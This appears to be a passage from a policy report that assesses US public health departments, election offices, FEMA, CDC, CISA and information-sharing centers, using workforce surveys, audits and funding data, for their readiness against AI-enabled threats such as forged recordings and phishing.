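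People also don't always do what they tell a survey they will do. The de Beaumont Foundation (2025) reports that 46% of state and local public health employees left their organizations between 2017 and 2021, a period that included the worst of the pandemic. Spread evenly, that is about 14% a year, well below the quarter who now plan to leave. Among employees who were 35 or younger, or had five or fewer years of experience, 75% left over the same period. This turnover matters because recognizing an unusual outbreak requires remembering what is normal. In 2024, 54% of the workforce had been at their agency for five years or less, and retirement plans have doubled among the older employees who do remember.

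Burnout is widespread among the epidemiologists who would investigate AI-enabled threats to public health. In 2024, 77% of epidemiologists reported symptoms of burnout, compared with 71% of public health employees overall (de Beaumont Foundation, 2025). Of the epidemiologists planning to leave within a year, 37% gave overload and burnout as reasons.

### Data skills and AI

Detecting an outbreak early depends partly on moving data quickly. More than 85% of local departments had an electronic system for disease reports in early 2024 or were installing one, according to NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024). More than 60% had no staff dedicated to informatics, the management and analysis of health data. Instead, an epidemiologist or IT employee does the work on top of other duties, or the state health department helps. About two-thirds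 of departments had trouble exchanging data with local, state or federal bodies, and 69% said their staff needed to get better at interpreting data.

States have improved faster. The number of informatics epidemiologists in state departments rose by 487 between 2021 and 2024, the largest increase in any field that CSTE tracks. The share of states with a lead epidemiologist for genomics, the work that would best reveal an altered pathogen, rose from 12% to 41%. More than half still had no such lead, and most had no staff dedicated to forecasting how an outbreak would spread. Forty-three states named data analysis as a training need, more than named any other.

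The published survey results on AI cover only health departments' own use of it. In early 2024, nearly three years ago, only 5% of local departments used AI, most often to draft communication materials. In ASTHO's more recent data, about two-thirds of state and territorial agencies used it, but mainly for administration and writing reports. Only six agencies (14%) used it to detect anomalies, track disease or build predictive models, the uses that would matter most for spotting an attack. ASTHO names Minnesota and California as states where such tools can find outbreaks weeks ahead of older systems. Agencies cited a lack of guidance on AI in public health (64%) and a lack of staff skills (55%) as obstacles. ASTHO also found that 63% had an AI policy, usually one covering the whole state government.

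NACCHO found that 78% of local health departments "perceived threats related to using AI", but their concerns were unreliable answers and data security in their own offices, not attackers using chatbots. NACCHO's preparedness survey listed 24 hazards, from droughts to active shooters, but not AI. The closest was "cyber-related service disruptions". While 51% of departments were very concerned about these, only 9% felt completely prepared, one of the widest gaps in the survey. State emergency managers gave similar answers in a Deloitte survey. Neither group has reported in a national survey how it would handle a forged health warning or an AI agent probing its disease database.

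### Dependence on federal money

CSTE found that federal money pays for about 83% of state epidemiology work and 84% of its staff. Local departments have more varied funding, but 71% receive federal preparedness money through the state. The federal share of the total budget varies by department. It is about 65% in Mississippi, down from 80% four years earlier, and 38% in Baltimore.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in March 2025, when the federal government announced it was withdrawing $11.4 billion it had allocated for pandemic response and public health infrastructure. The decision has been fought over in court since, according to KEYT's *From budget cuts to public distrust*. Mississippi lost $230 million. Edney told Trust for America's Health that the loss "didn't slam our budget, but it slammed our work", because the money was for extra projects, chiefly modernizing data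 systems for the next pandemic. He compared the unfinished work to a house on which construction stops before it has walls or a roof.

The loss of funding left systems unfinished and also forced the department to issue stop-work orders to small community organizations that had already begun their projects. Edney says nobody now wants to sign a contract with the state for fear that the money will vanish again. Health departments need such groups to reach people quickly with tests, medicine or accurate information. In Baltimore, Taylor said her department no longer gets the notice that used to come with a cut, typically six months to a year, in which it could retrain staff or find them other posts. Her department is looking at AI to automate some tasks as its funding shrinks.

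Edney and Taylor have a stake in the issue because both lead associations that press for public health funding, and Trust for America's Health campaigns for it too. Their experience was also not universal, since Edney said that Democratic-led states got their money back. But the kind of loss he describes fits what CSTE had found a year before the withdrawal, when almost half of the states said they had money to build new data systems but would need more to keep them running. A state that loses funding halfway through building a system has paid for new software but may still be receiving disease reports through the old system.

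Federal expertise is harder to measure than federal money. Edney said his state needs CDC's specialists for diseases it rarely sees, such as hantavirus. States were cut off from the agency during the change of administration, and he recalled worrying that something would happen before contact resumed. In the Pulse Check, 44% of state and local employees said information from federal health agencies had become much worse since 2024.

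CDC's own staff gave far gloomier answers when researchers at Michigan State University surveyed them anonymously between February and April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts*, 99% of respondents said federal changes had hobbled the agency's ability to respond to a pandemic or other emergency. The headline overstates the finding, because the 95% are a share of the 624 people who answered. Of these, 191 had already quit, nearly all of them entirely or mostly because of the federal changes. The other 433 are about 4% of the 9,769 employees CDC had in December 2025, after a 24% fall in staff, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. Angry employees had the strongest reason to reply, and the 99% agreement suggests that few others did. The survey shows that several hundred people with inside knowledge think the agency could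 not cope with an emergency, but not how common that opinion is among their colleagues. The complaints of state and local employees are better evidence that CDC's help has deteriorated, because they have less at stake in its internal disputes.

### Narrower legal powers

A department with enough staff and good data may still lack the authority to act. In *Weakened public health powers could hamper states' outbreak responses*, Stein (2026) reported that many states weakened their public health powers after the COVID-19 pandemic, and that experts worry this has left them less prepared for Ebola and other infectious diseases. In its 2022 profile, NACCHO listed the "removal of critical public health authorities" among the pandemic's lasting effects on local health leaders.

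How much this matters in an attack depends on the pathogen. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the urgent steps are to hand out antibiotics and close the contaminated building. With a contagious virus, each day that infected people are not isolated leads to more cases. An officer who must first get approval from elected politicians loses time while they meet, and must persuade them when there are still few patients and no proof of an attack.

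The trend is mixed. ASTHO's *Policy Trends Shaping Public Health Funding and Administration in 2026* describes a Hawaii law that formally authorizes the state's health department to prevent and deal with any threat to public or environmental health. The workforce surveys are little help in judging the overall balance. In NACCHO's preparedness survey, 25% of local departments named a lack of supporting authorities or policies as an obstacle, almost the same as in 2022, but the question covered administrative matters such as hiring and buying supplies quickly, not isolation orders or closures. Counting the powers that each health officer still holds would require reviewing each state's laws.

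Some officers may be unsure of the answer themselves. In the same survey, 39% of departments said their preparedness coordinators needed training in preparedness law, and the topics they most wanted to cover were emergency powers, emergency declarations and legal liability.

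## Surveys of election offices

Most election offices are as small as the emergency management agencies in Argonne's survey, but their workload is far more uneven. A township clerk may spend a couple of hours a week on elections for most of the year, then half the working week in the month before a vote.

### Small offices and fixed dates

Counts of election offices vary by source. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013) gives 10,072, including 5,312 townships in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin and another 1,620 in four New England states. Two-thirds of them had fewer than 5,000 registered voters. The Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) covers only 6,461 jurisdictions, probably because some states report their townships' figures by county.

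The best data on staff come from the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC) at Portland State University. EVIC (2025) published the results of its 2024 survey by size of jurisdiction. The hours in this table are the chief official's own estimates of time spent on elections.

| Registered voters | Share of offices | Median permanent staff | Weekly hours, quiet period | Weekly hours, peak | Median length of peak | Has a succession plan |
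|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 57% | 1 | 2 | 20 | 4 weeks | 25% |
| 5,001 to 25,000 | 27% | 3 | 10 | 40 | 6 weeks | 39% |
| 25,001 to 100,000 | 11% | 5 | 30 | 60 | 6 weeks | 39% |
| Over 100,000 | 5% | 12 | 40 | 60 | 6 weeks | 54% |

The median office has two permanent staff, including the chief official, who often do other work too. When EVIC asked how many staff worked only on elections, fewer than half of the officials reported any. The others had none or skipped the question. *Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and colleagues, 2025), the main report on the same survey, states that clerks in the smallest places spend most of their time on property records and titles. Some small offices stop other services until the election is over.

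Election offices rely on poll workers for extra staff during elections. The Election Assistance Commission reports that more than 772,000 poll workers staffed nearly 96,000 voting locations in 2024. They check in voters and hand out ballots, so few would be free to answer phones or trace a rumor. More than half of the smallest offices expected to hire no other temporary workers for that election.

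Because election dates are fixed, the value of outside help depends on when it arrives. A health department that receives a laboratory result three days late can still use it to protect people who have not yet fallen ill. Suppose a clerk sends a suspicious recording to a specialist who takes three days to reply. A month before the vote, that leaves almost four weeks to correct the story. If the clerk sends it on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, the reply arrives on Wednesday, when it may help a prosecutor but not the voters who stayed at home. Anyone planning a forgery also knows the date and can release it when the office is busiest.

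Because election dates are fixed, officials know long in advance when they will be most exposed and can prepare in the quiet months. Early and postal voting also reduce the number of people a last-minute lie can mislead, since only about 37% of voters in 2024 cast their ballots in person on Election Day. However, false claims about drop boxes or early voting sites could do damage for weeks before Election Day, when officials' workload peaks.

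### Who answered the surveys

EVIC sampled 3,105 officials, oversampling large jurisdictions because thousands of townships far outnumber them. It then weighted the responses to match the actual mix of jurisdictions. Between August and October 2024, 659 officials (21%) responded, online or on paper.

The Brennan Center runs the other large annual survey. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), it emailed all 8,760 officials on a national list between January 27 and February 26, 2026, and 834 (just under 10%) answered. The response rate was about the same for its *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), with 858 answers from 8,491 invitations.

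The Brennan Center and EVIC both adjust for jurisdiction size and publish margins of error of 3 to 4 percentage points. Those margins account for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that the nine in ten officials who did not answer the Brennan Center's email differ from those who did. Officials who have received threats, or who worry about AI, may have been more likely to reply. EVIC had a higher response rate, but it ran its survey in the last weeks before a presidential election, when the most overworked clerks had the least time to answer.

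Weighting makes a large difference to survey estimates of harassment. Gronke and colleagues report that a little over a third of election officials have experienced personal harassment. *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a report by the political reform group Issue One, cites the same survey for a figure of about 60%. The higher figure is probably unweighted and therefore dominated by large jurisdictions, where harassment is more common. The lower figure better describes the typical office.

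### How many officials leave

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000-2024* measured turnover without surveying officials, by compiling the names of 18,644 chief election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions and looking for changes. About 41% of the officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 election, the highest rate in at least 25 years (Parks 2025, *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*). The rate was 28% in 2004 and 39% in 2022.

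A loss of 41% in four years is roughly 12% a year, slightly less than the rate at which public health employees left between 2017 and 2021. More than a quarter of chief officials normally left every four years even before the hostility that followed the 2020 election, so that hostility cannot explain most of the departures. Turnover has still reduced experience, as the share of chief officials with six or more years in the role fell from 60% in 2006 to 47% in 2024, according to News From The States. But nearly 60% of the replacements had worked in elections before, and almost 80% had worked in government.

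Issue One used government websites, election results and news reports to track turnover among chief election officials in 11 western states, where a county official usually runs elections. Half of the 414 counties changed their chief election official between November 2020 and November 2025, and 32 counties lost at least two. About three-quarters of those who left did so voluntarily, which includes ordinary retirement. Turnover affected 80% of counties where the 2020 presidential race was decided by five points or less, but only 40% of those where the margin exceeded 50 points. Issue One takes this as a sign that scrutiny and harassment drove people out. But close counties may also differ in other ways, such as size, and the largest counties had more turnover than the smallest (60% against 45%).

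The finding that every Arizona county had turnover partly reflects how the state's counties divide the job. They usually split it between an elected recorder and an appointed elections director, so each county has two chances to lose someone. If each post had an even chance of changing hands, three-quarters of counties would have at least one change. But some of the turnover was extreme. In Cochise County, five people, including one interim director, held the director's job within two and a half years. The first resigned from what she called a "physically and emotionally threatening" workplace after county supervisors had illegally asked her to release ballots for a hand count.

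When clerks leave, they take with them their knowledge of whom to call at the sheriff's department or the state election office, but only 32% of officials in EVIC's survey had a succession plan. Of those without one, about a third said it was too soon, another third said it was not their role, and only 15% said they had not had time. Nearly a quarter of all officials surveyed were considering retiring before 2028.

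Filling the posts below them is also difficult. Among officials with an opinion, 64% said hiring permanent staff had become harder, and the most common problem was that applicants had little or no election experience.

### Money, threats and federal help

Local taxes and reimbursements from other local governments pay for most election work, and grants cover a small share. Election offices are therefore less exposed to federal budget cuts than health departments, whose salaries often depend on federal money. The federal government mainly provided election offices with services, such as briefings on foreign interference and security assessments of their buildings. CISA cut these sharply in 2025, and the FBI closed a task force that had shared information about foreign deception with state and local officials, according to the Brennan Center.

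In the 2026 survey, 75% of officials said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts. Some may never have used the federal services, so the figure does not show how many offices lost services they relied on. Satisfaction with federal support fell from just over half of officials in 2024 to 45% in 2026, while satisfaction with local government rose from 86% to 92%, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). Large majorities said that security training (86%) and guidance on new threats (83%) would be beneficial, though this is easy to agree with and does not show that a clerk would have time for the training.

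In 2024, 86% of officials told EVIC that they had enough funding, but in 2026, 80% told the Brennan Center that their budgets needed to grow over the next five years. These answers are consistent if an office can afford this year's election but expects costs to rise. When EVIC offered four ways to spend a lasting increase, officials most often chose better buildings, followed closely by training and more staff. New equipment or technology came last overall, although mid-sized offices favored it. Mid-sized offices have too many voters for the clerk to know personally and too few staff to run several communication channels.

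About 32% of officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey reported threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38% in 2025. If the question covers an official's whole career, as its wording suggests, the share can fall only if people who had such experiences left or different people answered. The decline may not mean the work has become safer.

Harassment can also weaken an office's response to AI-enabled threats. Gronke and colleagues found that 30% of officials had reduced their contact with the public in response to threats or harassment. In the earlier robocall example, the county learned of the forgery only because a resident called to ask about it. An office that has stopped answering its phone directly, or whose clerk no longer attends community meetings, will probably hear of a forgery later and have fewer people ready to repeat its correction.

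Routine demands are growing as well. In 2024, 64% of officials were spending more time on public records requests than four years earlier, and 48% were spending more time on citizens' complaints. In jurisdictions with over 100,000 voters, the shares were 87% and 81%.

### AI use, worry and preparation

In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 16% of election officials said they use AI in their work, up from 5% in 2024 and about 8% in 2025. They mostly use it to draft social media posts and press releases and to create graphics. AI vendors had approached 19% of officials. The survey is also the source of press reports that 16% of election offices use AI and that about half want guidance on it, though the 16% is a share of officials, not offices.

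In the survey, 46% of election officials wanted guidance from government agencies on using AI in election administration, up from 31% in 2024, while 19% did not. Such guidance might not help an office defend an election against AI, for example by explaining how to respond to a forged recording of its clerk.

Concern about AI is more common than its use. In the same survey, 63% of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74% were concerned that false information online would do so. The question about AI did not distinguish forged recordings from other possible problems, such as large numbers of machine-written records requests.

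The survey does not show whether officials are prepared for the AI threats that worry them. It found that 71% had done some planning for at least one of several possible disruptions, but the examples the Brennan Center names are demands for access to voting machines and voter data, and changes to postal services. Neither involves AI. The share that had planned for any particular disruption could also be much lower than 71%.

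Before the midterms, 80% of election officials planned to coordinate with law enforcement, which would have to trace a fraudulent call. Only 54% planned to coordinate with state or local IT agencies, which an office would need after a break-in. EVIC's *2025 LEO Survey* included questions on technology, cybersecurity and AI, but the briefs EVIC released in October and November 2026 are about job satisfaction and how officials feel about their work.

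In EVIC's 2024 survey, 19% of election officials called misinformation a serious problem and 48% a minor one. Votebeat (2025) reported that nearly half of officials in the largest jurisdictions considered it serious, while those in the smallest were five times as likely as those in the largest to say it was no problem. Small offices may be right, because attackers gain little from misleading a few hundred voters and residents often know the clerk. But they were also protected by the effort a convincing forgery took, and cheap voice cloning removes much of that effort. The offices with the fewest staff may also be the least likely to think they need a plan.

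The worry may be excessive. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted. Traditional sources of influence mattered more, and it is hard to persuade large numbers of people. This argument concerns the outcomes of whole elections, so it applies less well to a false message about two polling places. Such a message can stop people from voting if they believe it for a day, even if their political opinions don't change. Those people are harmed even if the election result stays the same. The tools have also had two years to improve since the 2024 elections.

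### What confidence is worth

Shortly before the November 2024 election, 98.5% of officials told EVIC they were confident in their office's ability to run it. When the University of Michigan surveyed officials in Michigan's cities and townships in spring 2026, they were similarly confident about that November's election but wary of disinformation (CLOSUP, *Michigan local governments highly confident in election integrity, wary of disinformation*, 2026).

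This confidence is partly justified for ordinary election work. The median official has worked in elections for 11 years and gets clear feedback after each one, because queues, missing ballots and counting errors are hard to overlook. Parks noted that almost nine in ten voters thought the 2024 election was well run, which also supports the officials' confidence. Paul Manson, EVIC's research director, was more cautious, telling Votebeat that "there are still a lot of cracks in the system" and that a closer result would have produced a different reaction.

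The 98.5% figure is nevertheless almost useless for finding the offices that need help. Offices with one employee and offices with fifty gave nearly the same answer, although they would not cope equally well with a serious disruption. All chief officials also have a professional reason to reassure voters, and about half are elected, even if a confidential survey reduces the pressure to sound reassuring.

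Officials' confidence in their own abilities is weakest as evidence where they have had no practice. Few clerks have ever had to deny a forged recording of their own voice, so most have no experience from which to judge how well they would do it. Health departments rated themselves on each hazard separately, but the election surveys contain no comparable ratings. Researchers would learn more by asking about a specific task, such as how long the office would need to publish a correction at 6 p.m. on the day before a vote, than by asking again about general confidence.

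### Steps that need no AI skill

Much of the useful preparation is ordinary office work, such as moving the office's website and email to a .gov address, which only government bodies can register. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reports that Check Point, a cybersecurity company, counted about 1,300 newly registered web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026 alone. Many of these will belong to campaigns and civic groups, but a voter cannot easily tell which ones. An office that consistently uses a .gov address can give voters one simple rule for recognizing its messages. The change may require help from the county's IT staff, so it is best made in the quiet months between elections.

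A verified contact list is even cheaper. It holds direct phone numbers for the state election office, the sheriff, the county attorney, phone companies and local radio stations, all checked before the election season. The list also protects the office itself. If a caller who sounds like the state's election director asks for a password, the deputy can hang up and dial the number on the list. This works however good the imitation is, because the deputy does not have to judge the voice. It also protects against AI-written phishing emails, which States United's *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election* names among the threats to election offices. But the list goes out of date. About one chief official in eight leaves each year, so an office would need to check it before every election.

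Corrections prepared in advance save an election office the most time in a crisis. The office can write short notices with blanks for the date and polling place, have the county attorney approve them, and decide who will post and repeat them. After its exercise in Arizona, the Brennan Center recommended rapid-response communications plans of this kind, along with regular checks for people impersonating the office. With an approved notice, issuing a correction takes a few minutes instead of an evening of drafting and legal review, though someone still has to be there to publish it.

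None of these steps requires anyone to know how AI works. The surveys do not show how many offices have taken them.

### Judging whether a recording is forged

As in the robocall example, clerks can often avoid this judgment by checking the facts instead of the recording. The Brennan Center's *How to Detect and Guard Against Deceptive AI-Generated Election Information* (2024) similarly notes that voters can limit the spread of fakes with long-established fact-checking habits.

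The difficult cases involve events the clerk did not witness. Ahmed described a convincing image of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, which the Brennan Center obtained in its tests of AI tools. A clerk could compare the image with the real drop box or with security camera footage. With an audio clip of a poll worker apparently agreeing to throw away ballots, the clerk would have much less to check. The worker will deny it whether it is real or not, so someone trained in forensic analysis would have to examine the file.

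If the office accepts a forged recording as real, it may suspend an innocent worker on the eve of an election and give a false story official support. If it dismisses a real recording as fake, it covers up misconduct and loses the credibility it needs for its next correction. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a related problem called the liar's dividend, in which people escape blame for misconduct by claiming that genuine evidence is AI-generated.

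Consumer tools do not yet reliably identify AI-generated images. A California law requires AI companies to include data on the origin of the images their products generate and to offer free detection tools. After the law took effect, the Brennan Center repeated its test of chatbots, which still failed to spot AI-generated images. Visible labels are also unreliable. Google's Gemini put a watermark on its images in the spring of 2026 but had stopped by October.

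Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025), in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, suggest that election offices embed digital markers in their official content to prove that it is genuine. They want state and federal agencies, starting with CISA, to develop and test the tools with election offices. They also call for statewide teams of "cyber navigators", specialists who help local offices with computer security. Markers would help reporters and social media companies confirm an official video, but they would do little for a voter who hears a forged message on the phone, because the call has no marker to look for and the voter can only check the message against the office's published information.

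## Staffing records and audits of federal and state help

A county with a single emergency manager can still get through a serious flood because the American system is designed to provide outside help. Clerks and health officers rely on similar help. A small agency's capacity in a crisis therefore depends on its helpers' staffing as well as its own, and on whether those helpers are available at the time.

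Sharing specialists saves money when agencies need them at different times. Fifty counties that each need a malware analyst for one week a year can share one, though none could justify hiring its own. Sharing fails when all fifty need the analyst in the same week, which some AI-enabled threats make more likely. An attacker who has one convincing message for a county clerk can send a version of it to every clerk in the state at almost no extra cost.

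### The audit of FEMA

GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), published in August, took 16 months. The auditors analyzed FEMA's payroll data and disaster deployment records, read the orders and memos behind the staff cuts, and interviewed officials at headquarters and in all ten regions. They compared FEMA's decisions with the federal government's guide to workforce planning. Under that guide, an agency works out what staff its mission requires, compares that with the staff it has, and plans how to close the gap.

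The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so the last row of this table covers about seven and a half months.

| Period | Average number of staff | Hires | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 22,855 | 3,952 | 2,767 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 23,863 | 4,275 | 2,791 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 25,134 | 2,907 | 4,321 |
| October 1, 2025 to May 16, 2026 | 21,742 | 134 | 2,545 |

Departures from FEMA rose by 55% in fiscal 2025, to about 17% of the workforce, yet the average number of staff also rose. The average covers 26 pay periods, so someone who left in September still counts for nearly the whole year. FEMA had also hired almost 1,500 more people than it lost in fiscal 2024, and it probably took on temporary workers after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in the autumn of 2024. The drop is clearer in a single-day count of 20,968 employees on April 18, 2026, which was 17% below the fiscal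 2025 average.

FEMA replaced hardly any of the staff who left. A hiring freeze began in January 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, partly lifted it in May 2026.

The losses were heaviest among senior staff. FEMA normally has 95 to 100 senior executives and loses about 13 a year. Between January 20, 2025 and January 10, 2026, it lost 58. Officials at headquarters and in seven of the ten regions told GAO they had lost leaders and institutional knowledge, and some regions now have many managers filling posts temporarily. Officials in another region said the loss of leaders had not affected it much.

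About 1,500 employees left through programs that paid people to resign or retire early. DHS and FEMA did not target these offers at overstaffed offices or withhold them from understaffed ones, and the share of staff who accepted ranged from 4% to 14% across regions. In early 2026, DHS and FEMA chose not to renew the contracts of 152 on-call disaster employees, but FEMA began offering them new appointments in May.

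The auditors' main criticism is that nobody analyzed what staff FEMA needed before making these cuts. FEMA withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025 and had not replaced it by July 2026. When DHS asked for a staffing plan in late 2025, FEMA's program and regional offices recommended keeping about 23,000 employees. The plan FEMA submitted that December included 11,383, according to court filings that GAO cites, and GAO found no sign that this number was based on the agency's workload. By April 2026, FEMA was about 2,000 employees short of its offices' recommendation.

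DHS agreed with GAO's recommendations but said FEMA would not start a new strategic plan or workforce analysis until it had a confirmed administrator. GAO objected to the delay. Cameron Hamilton has since become FEMA's administrator, so that reason for waiting should no longer apply.

The audit shows that FEMA shed thousands of people without finding out what it would no longer be able to do, but it did not measure how well FEMA performed before and after the cuts. Politicians have drawn firmer conclusions than this evidence allows. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' press release *Ranking Member Thompson* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat called the audit confirmation that the cuts had damaged FEMA's ability to respond to disasters. Chris Currie, who directed the audit, said in an interview for GAO's *At FEMA, Staff Reductions And Lack of Planning May Impact Readiness*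 (2026) that FEMA was in a weaker position to respond. That is a reasonable judgment from someone who has studied the agency for years, but it goes beyond what the audit measured.

### How many people FEMA could send

Most of FEMA's disaster staff are not available to deploy to a new emergency. At the start of the 2024 hurricane season, 17% were available. The figure was 4% in November 2024, after the two hurricanes, and 15% on July 4, 2025, when floods in Texas killed more than 130 people.

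Workload explains these percentages better than the staff cuts do. The 4% figure dates from before the cuts, when FEMA had just sent a record 13,500 employees into the field. FEMA also works on old disasters for years, and in June 2026 it was still handling 1,079 open disaster declarations. It can pull people off those cases for an urgent rescue, so it could send more than 15%, but doing so slows recovery in the places they leave. After the 2024 hurricanes, FEMA also had to deploy employees who had not finished their training.

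The DHS Surge Capacity Force supplements FEMA's staff with volunteers from other parts of DHS and from other federal departments, such as the Treasury. FEMA expected about 240 of them to be available for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025. The agencies that supply the volunteers had cut their own staff. Even 600 people would have been less than 5% of the 2024 deployment, so the loss of FEMA's own employees reduces the number of available responders more. But in June 2025, before the surge force shrank, FEMA told GAO that it planned to use the force to fill its staffing gaps.

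FEMA's disaster staff mostly know how to run relief programs, move supplies and pay claims. They would be valuable after a biological attack, or a cyberattack that cut off a city's water, because a county would then need hundreds of people for ordinary relief work. But they could do little to help a clerk dealing with a forged recording or an IT department trying to find out what an AI agent had done inside its database.

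### Specialists at CDC and CISA

CDC and CISA have more of the skills those cases require, but both have shrunk. CDC's staff has fallen by 24%, or about 3,100 people. The total matters less to a local health department than whether a particular expert still works there. A state may need CDC's specialists in a rare disease once in ten years, and if the three people who know that disease have left, the headcount hardly changes.

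CISA has gone from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400, a loss that Bhakta (2026) rounds to one-third in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. In *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported an administration plan for a larger cut of 1,300 people, including about half of the full-time staff.

The change affected election offices most directly. Before each federal election through 2024, CISA had briefed them on threats, checked their buildings, scanned their systems for weaknesses and helped them respond to incidents, according to congressional testimony from the Brennan Center (2026). It also ran tabletop exercises. Its ten regional offices had election advisers, so a clerk without an IT department had a specific person to call. On Election Day in 2024, CISA ran a war room where federal, state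 and local officials could compare what they were seeing.

The administration forced out the regional advisers and paused much of the remaining election work, Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez reported for CNN in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted*. Officials in a few states still obtained security assessments, sometimes by not mentioning that the request concerned elections. But CISA was largely absent from the November 2025 elections in several states, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

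The administration began to rebuild the service in the summer of 2026. In July it told congressional staff that it would reassign remaining CISA employees as liaisons to election officials. In August, 85 days before the midterms, CISA held a conference call for state officials. Landers described the call in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* as one of the agency's first broad efforts to reach them. A 13-page election security plan followed on September 24, more than a month late.

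Associated Press' *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of federal help in this period. The plan states that DHS had "consistently supported" CISA's services to election officials. But several secretaries of state, who oversee elections in most states, said live tabletop exercises and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system to find its weak points, had not been available before the midterms.

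Most of the officials who complained by name are Democrats, but other evidence supports them. Sneed and colleagues reported that a CISA official told congressional staff in a closed briefing that the agency no longer had enough people to provide its usual help before the midterms. The Republican officials they interviewed described replacing CISA's services and did not claim that the services had continued. On the eve of the vote, the New York Times expected CISA to be largely absent on Election Day, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

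CISA is now hiring. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in September the agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. If all of the roughly 250 start work, they will replace about a quarter of those who left. But the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA and could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). In October, CISA began a yearlong review of its services, so local offices may not know until late 2027 what they can ask it for.

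Hiring will not restore everything at once. Geoff Hale, one of the election specialists who left CISA, told CNN that the country had a 14-to-18-month gap in its information about election threats. New liaisons must also get to know thousands of officials, some of whom have since made other arrangements.

### Information sharing centers

An information sharing center uses an attack on one member to warn the others. Suppose an attacker emails the same infected invoice to 200 county offices. One clerk finds it odd and reports it, or the center's monitoring equipment flags it. Analysts examine the file and send every member its technical fingerprint and the address it came from, so the other offices can block it. The center recognizes the pattern sooner when more offices report.

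The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) does this for state and local governments, and the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) does it for election offices. The federal government used to fund both but has withdrawn its money, and both now charge for membership.

EI-ISAC lost its federal funding in March 2025. According to CNN, it still has members across 44 states. In some of those states the state election office pays for every local office's membership, and in others each local office buys its own. Membership could therefore include almost every office in one state and only a handful in another, so the state count does not show how many of the country's thousands of election offices still get EI-ISAC's warnings.

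In April 2026, Congress tried to reverse the decision by telling DHS, in a document accompanying its budget, to keep funding EI-ISAC and an election adviser in every CISA region. In September, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee elections, wrote in a letter that EI-ISAC had received none of the more than $39.6 million available (Senator Padilla's office, 2026). They argued that the center could no longer reach communities that "have not, or cannot" pay.

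Membership fees probably drive out the offices that most need outside warnings, since a large county can also buy warnings from a security company. The remaining members also lose information, because attackers may now test new techniques on small towns unnoticed. But free membership never guaranteed that an office used the service. For example, a clerk who doesn't know who manages the firewall can't use a warning to block an address on it.

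State governments also seek less help from the centers now. The share of states that said they turned to MS-ISAC when they had a cyber incident fell from 57% in 2024 to 24% in the latest survey.

### What state security chiefs report

That survey is NASCIO and Deloitte's *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026), the ninth in a series that began in 2010. It went out in late October 2025 to each state's chief information security officer, who is responsible for protecting the state government's computers and data. All 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands answered, though one did not finish it.

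| Share of state security chiefs | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very confident that state data is protected | 48% | not given | 22% |
| Say staff have the skills they need | 38% | 47% | 22% |
| Name lack of money as a top-five barrier | 25% | 35% | 59% |
| Turn to MS-ISAC in an incident | 58% | 57% | 24% |
| Turn to Homeland Security in an incident | 48% | 41% | 25% |
| Outsource at least some incident response | 27% | 53% | 65% |

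The complete response rules out the nonresponse bias that weakens the surveys of local agencies. But the results are still the opinions of about 50 people, and those people change between editions. The 2024 edition put chiefs' average time in the job at under two years, so most of those who answered in 2022 had probably left by 2025. Part of the fall in confidence could come from differences between the officials who answered each time.

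The answers about actions are more reliable than those about confidence, because a chief knows whether the state pays a contractor to respond to break-ins. The share who say their state does has more than doubled in four years. States have moved from free federal help toward help they have to buy, and their budgets are tighter. Eight states reported a cut in their security budget, compared with none in 2024, and the share reporting an increase of 6% or more fell from 40% to 22%. The budget question, as printed, covers 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear whether the answers include the federal cuts of 2025.

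The drop in the share of chiefs who think their staff have the right skills is harder to interpret, because recruitment has become easier. Half of the chiefs named a shortage of security professionals as a top barrier in 2022, compared with 22% in the latest survey. NASCIO and Deloitte suggest that states can find people but cannot afford enough of them. The job may also have become harder, since a chief who now expects attackers to use AI would consider the same skills less adequate.

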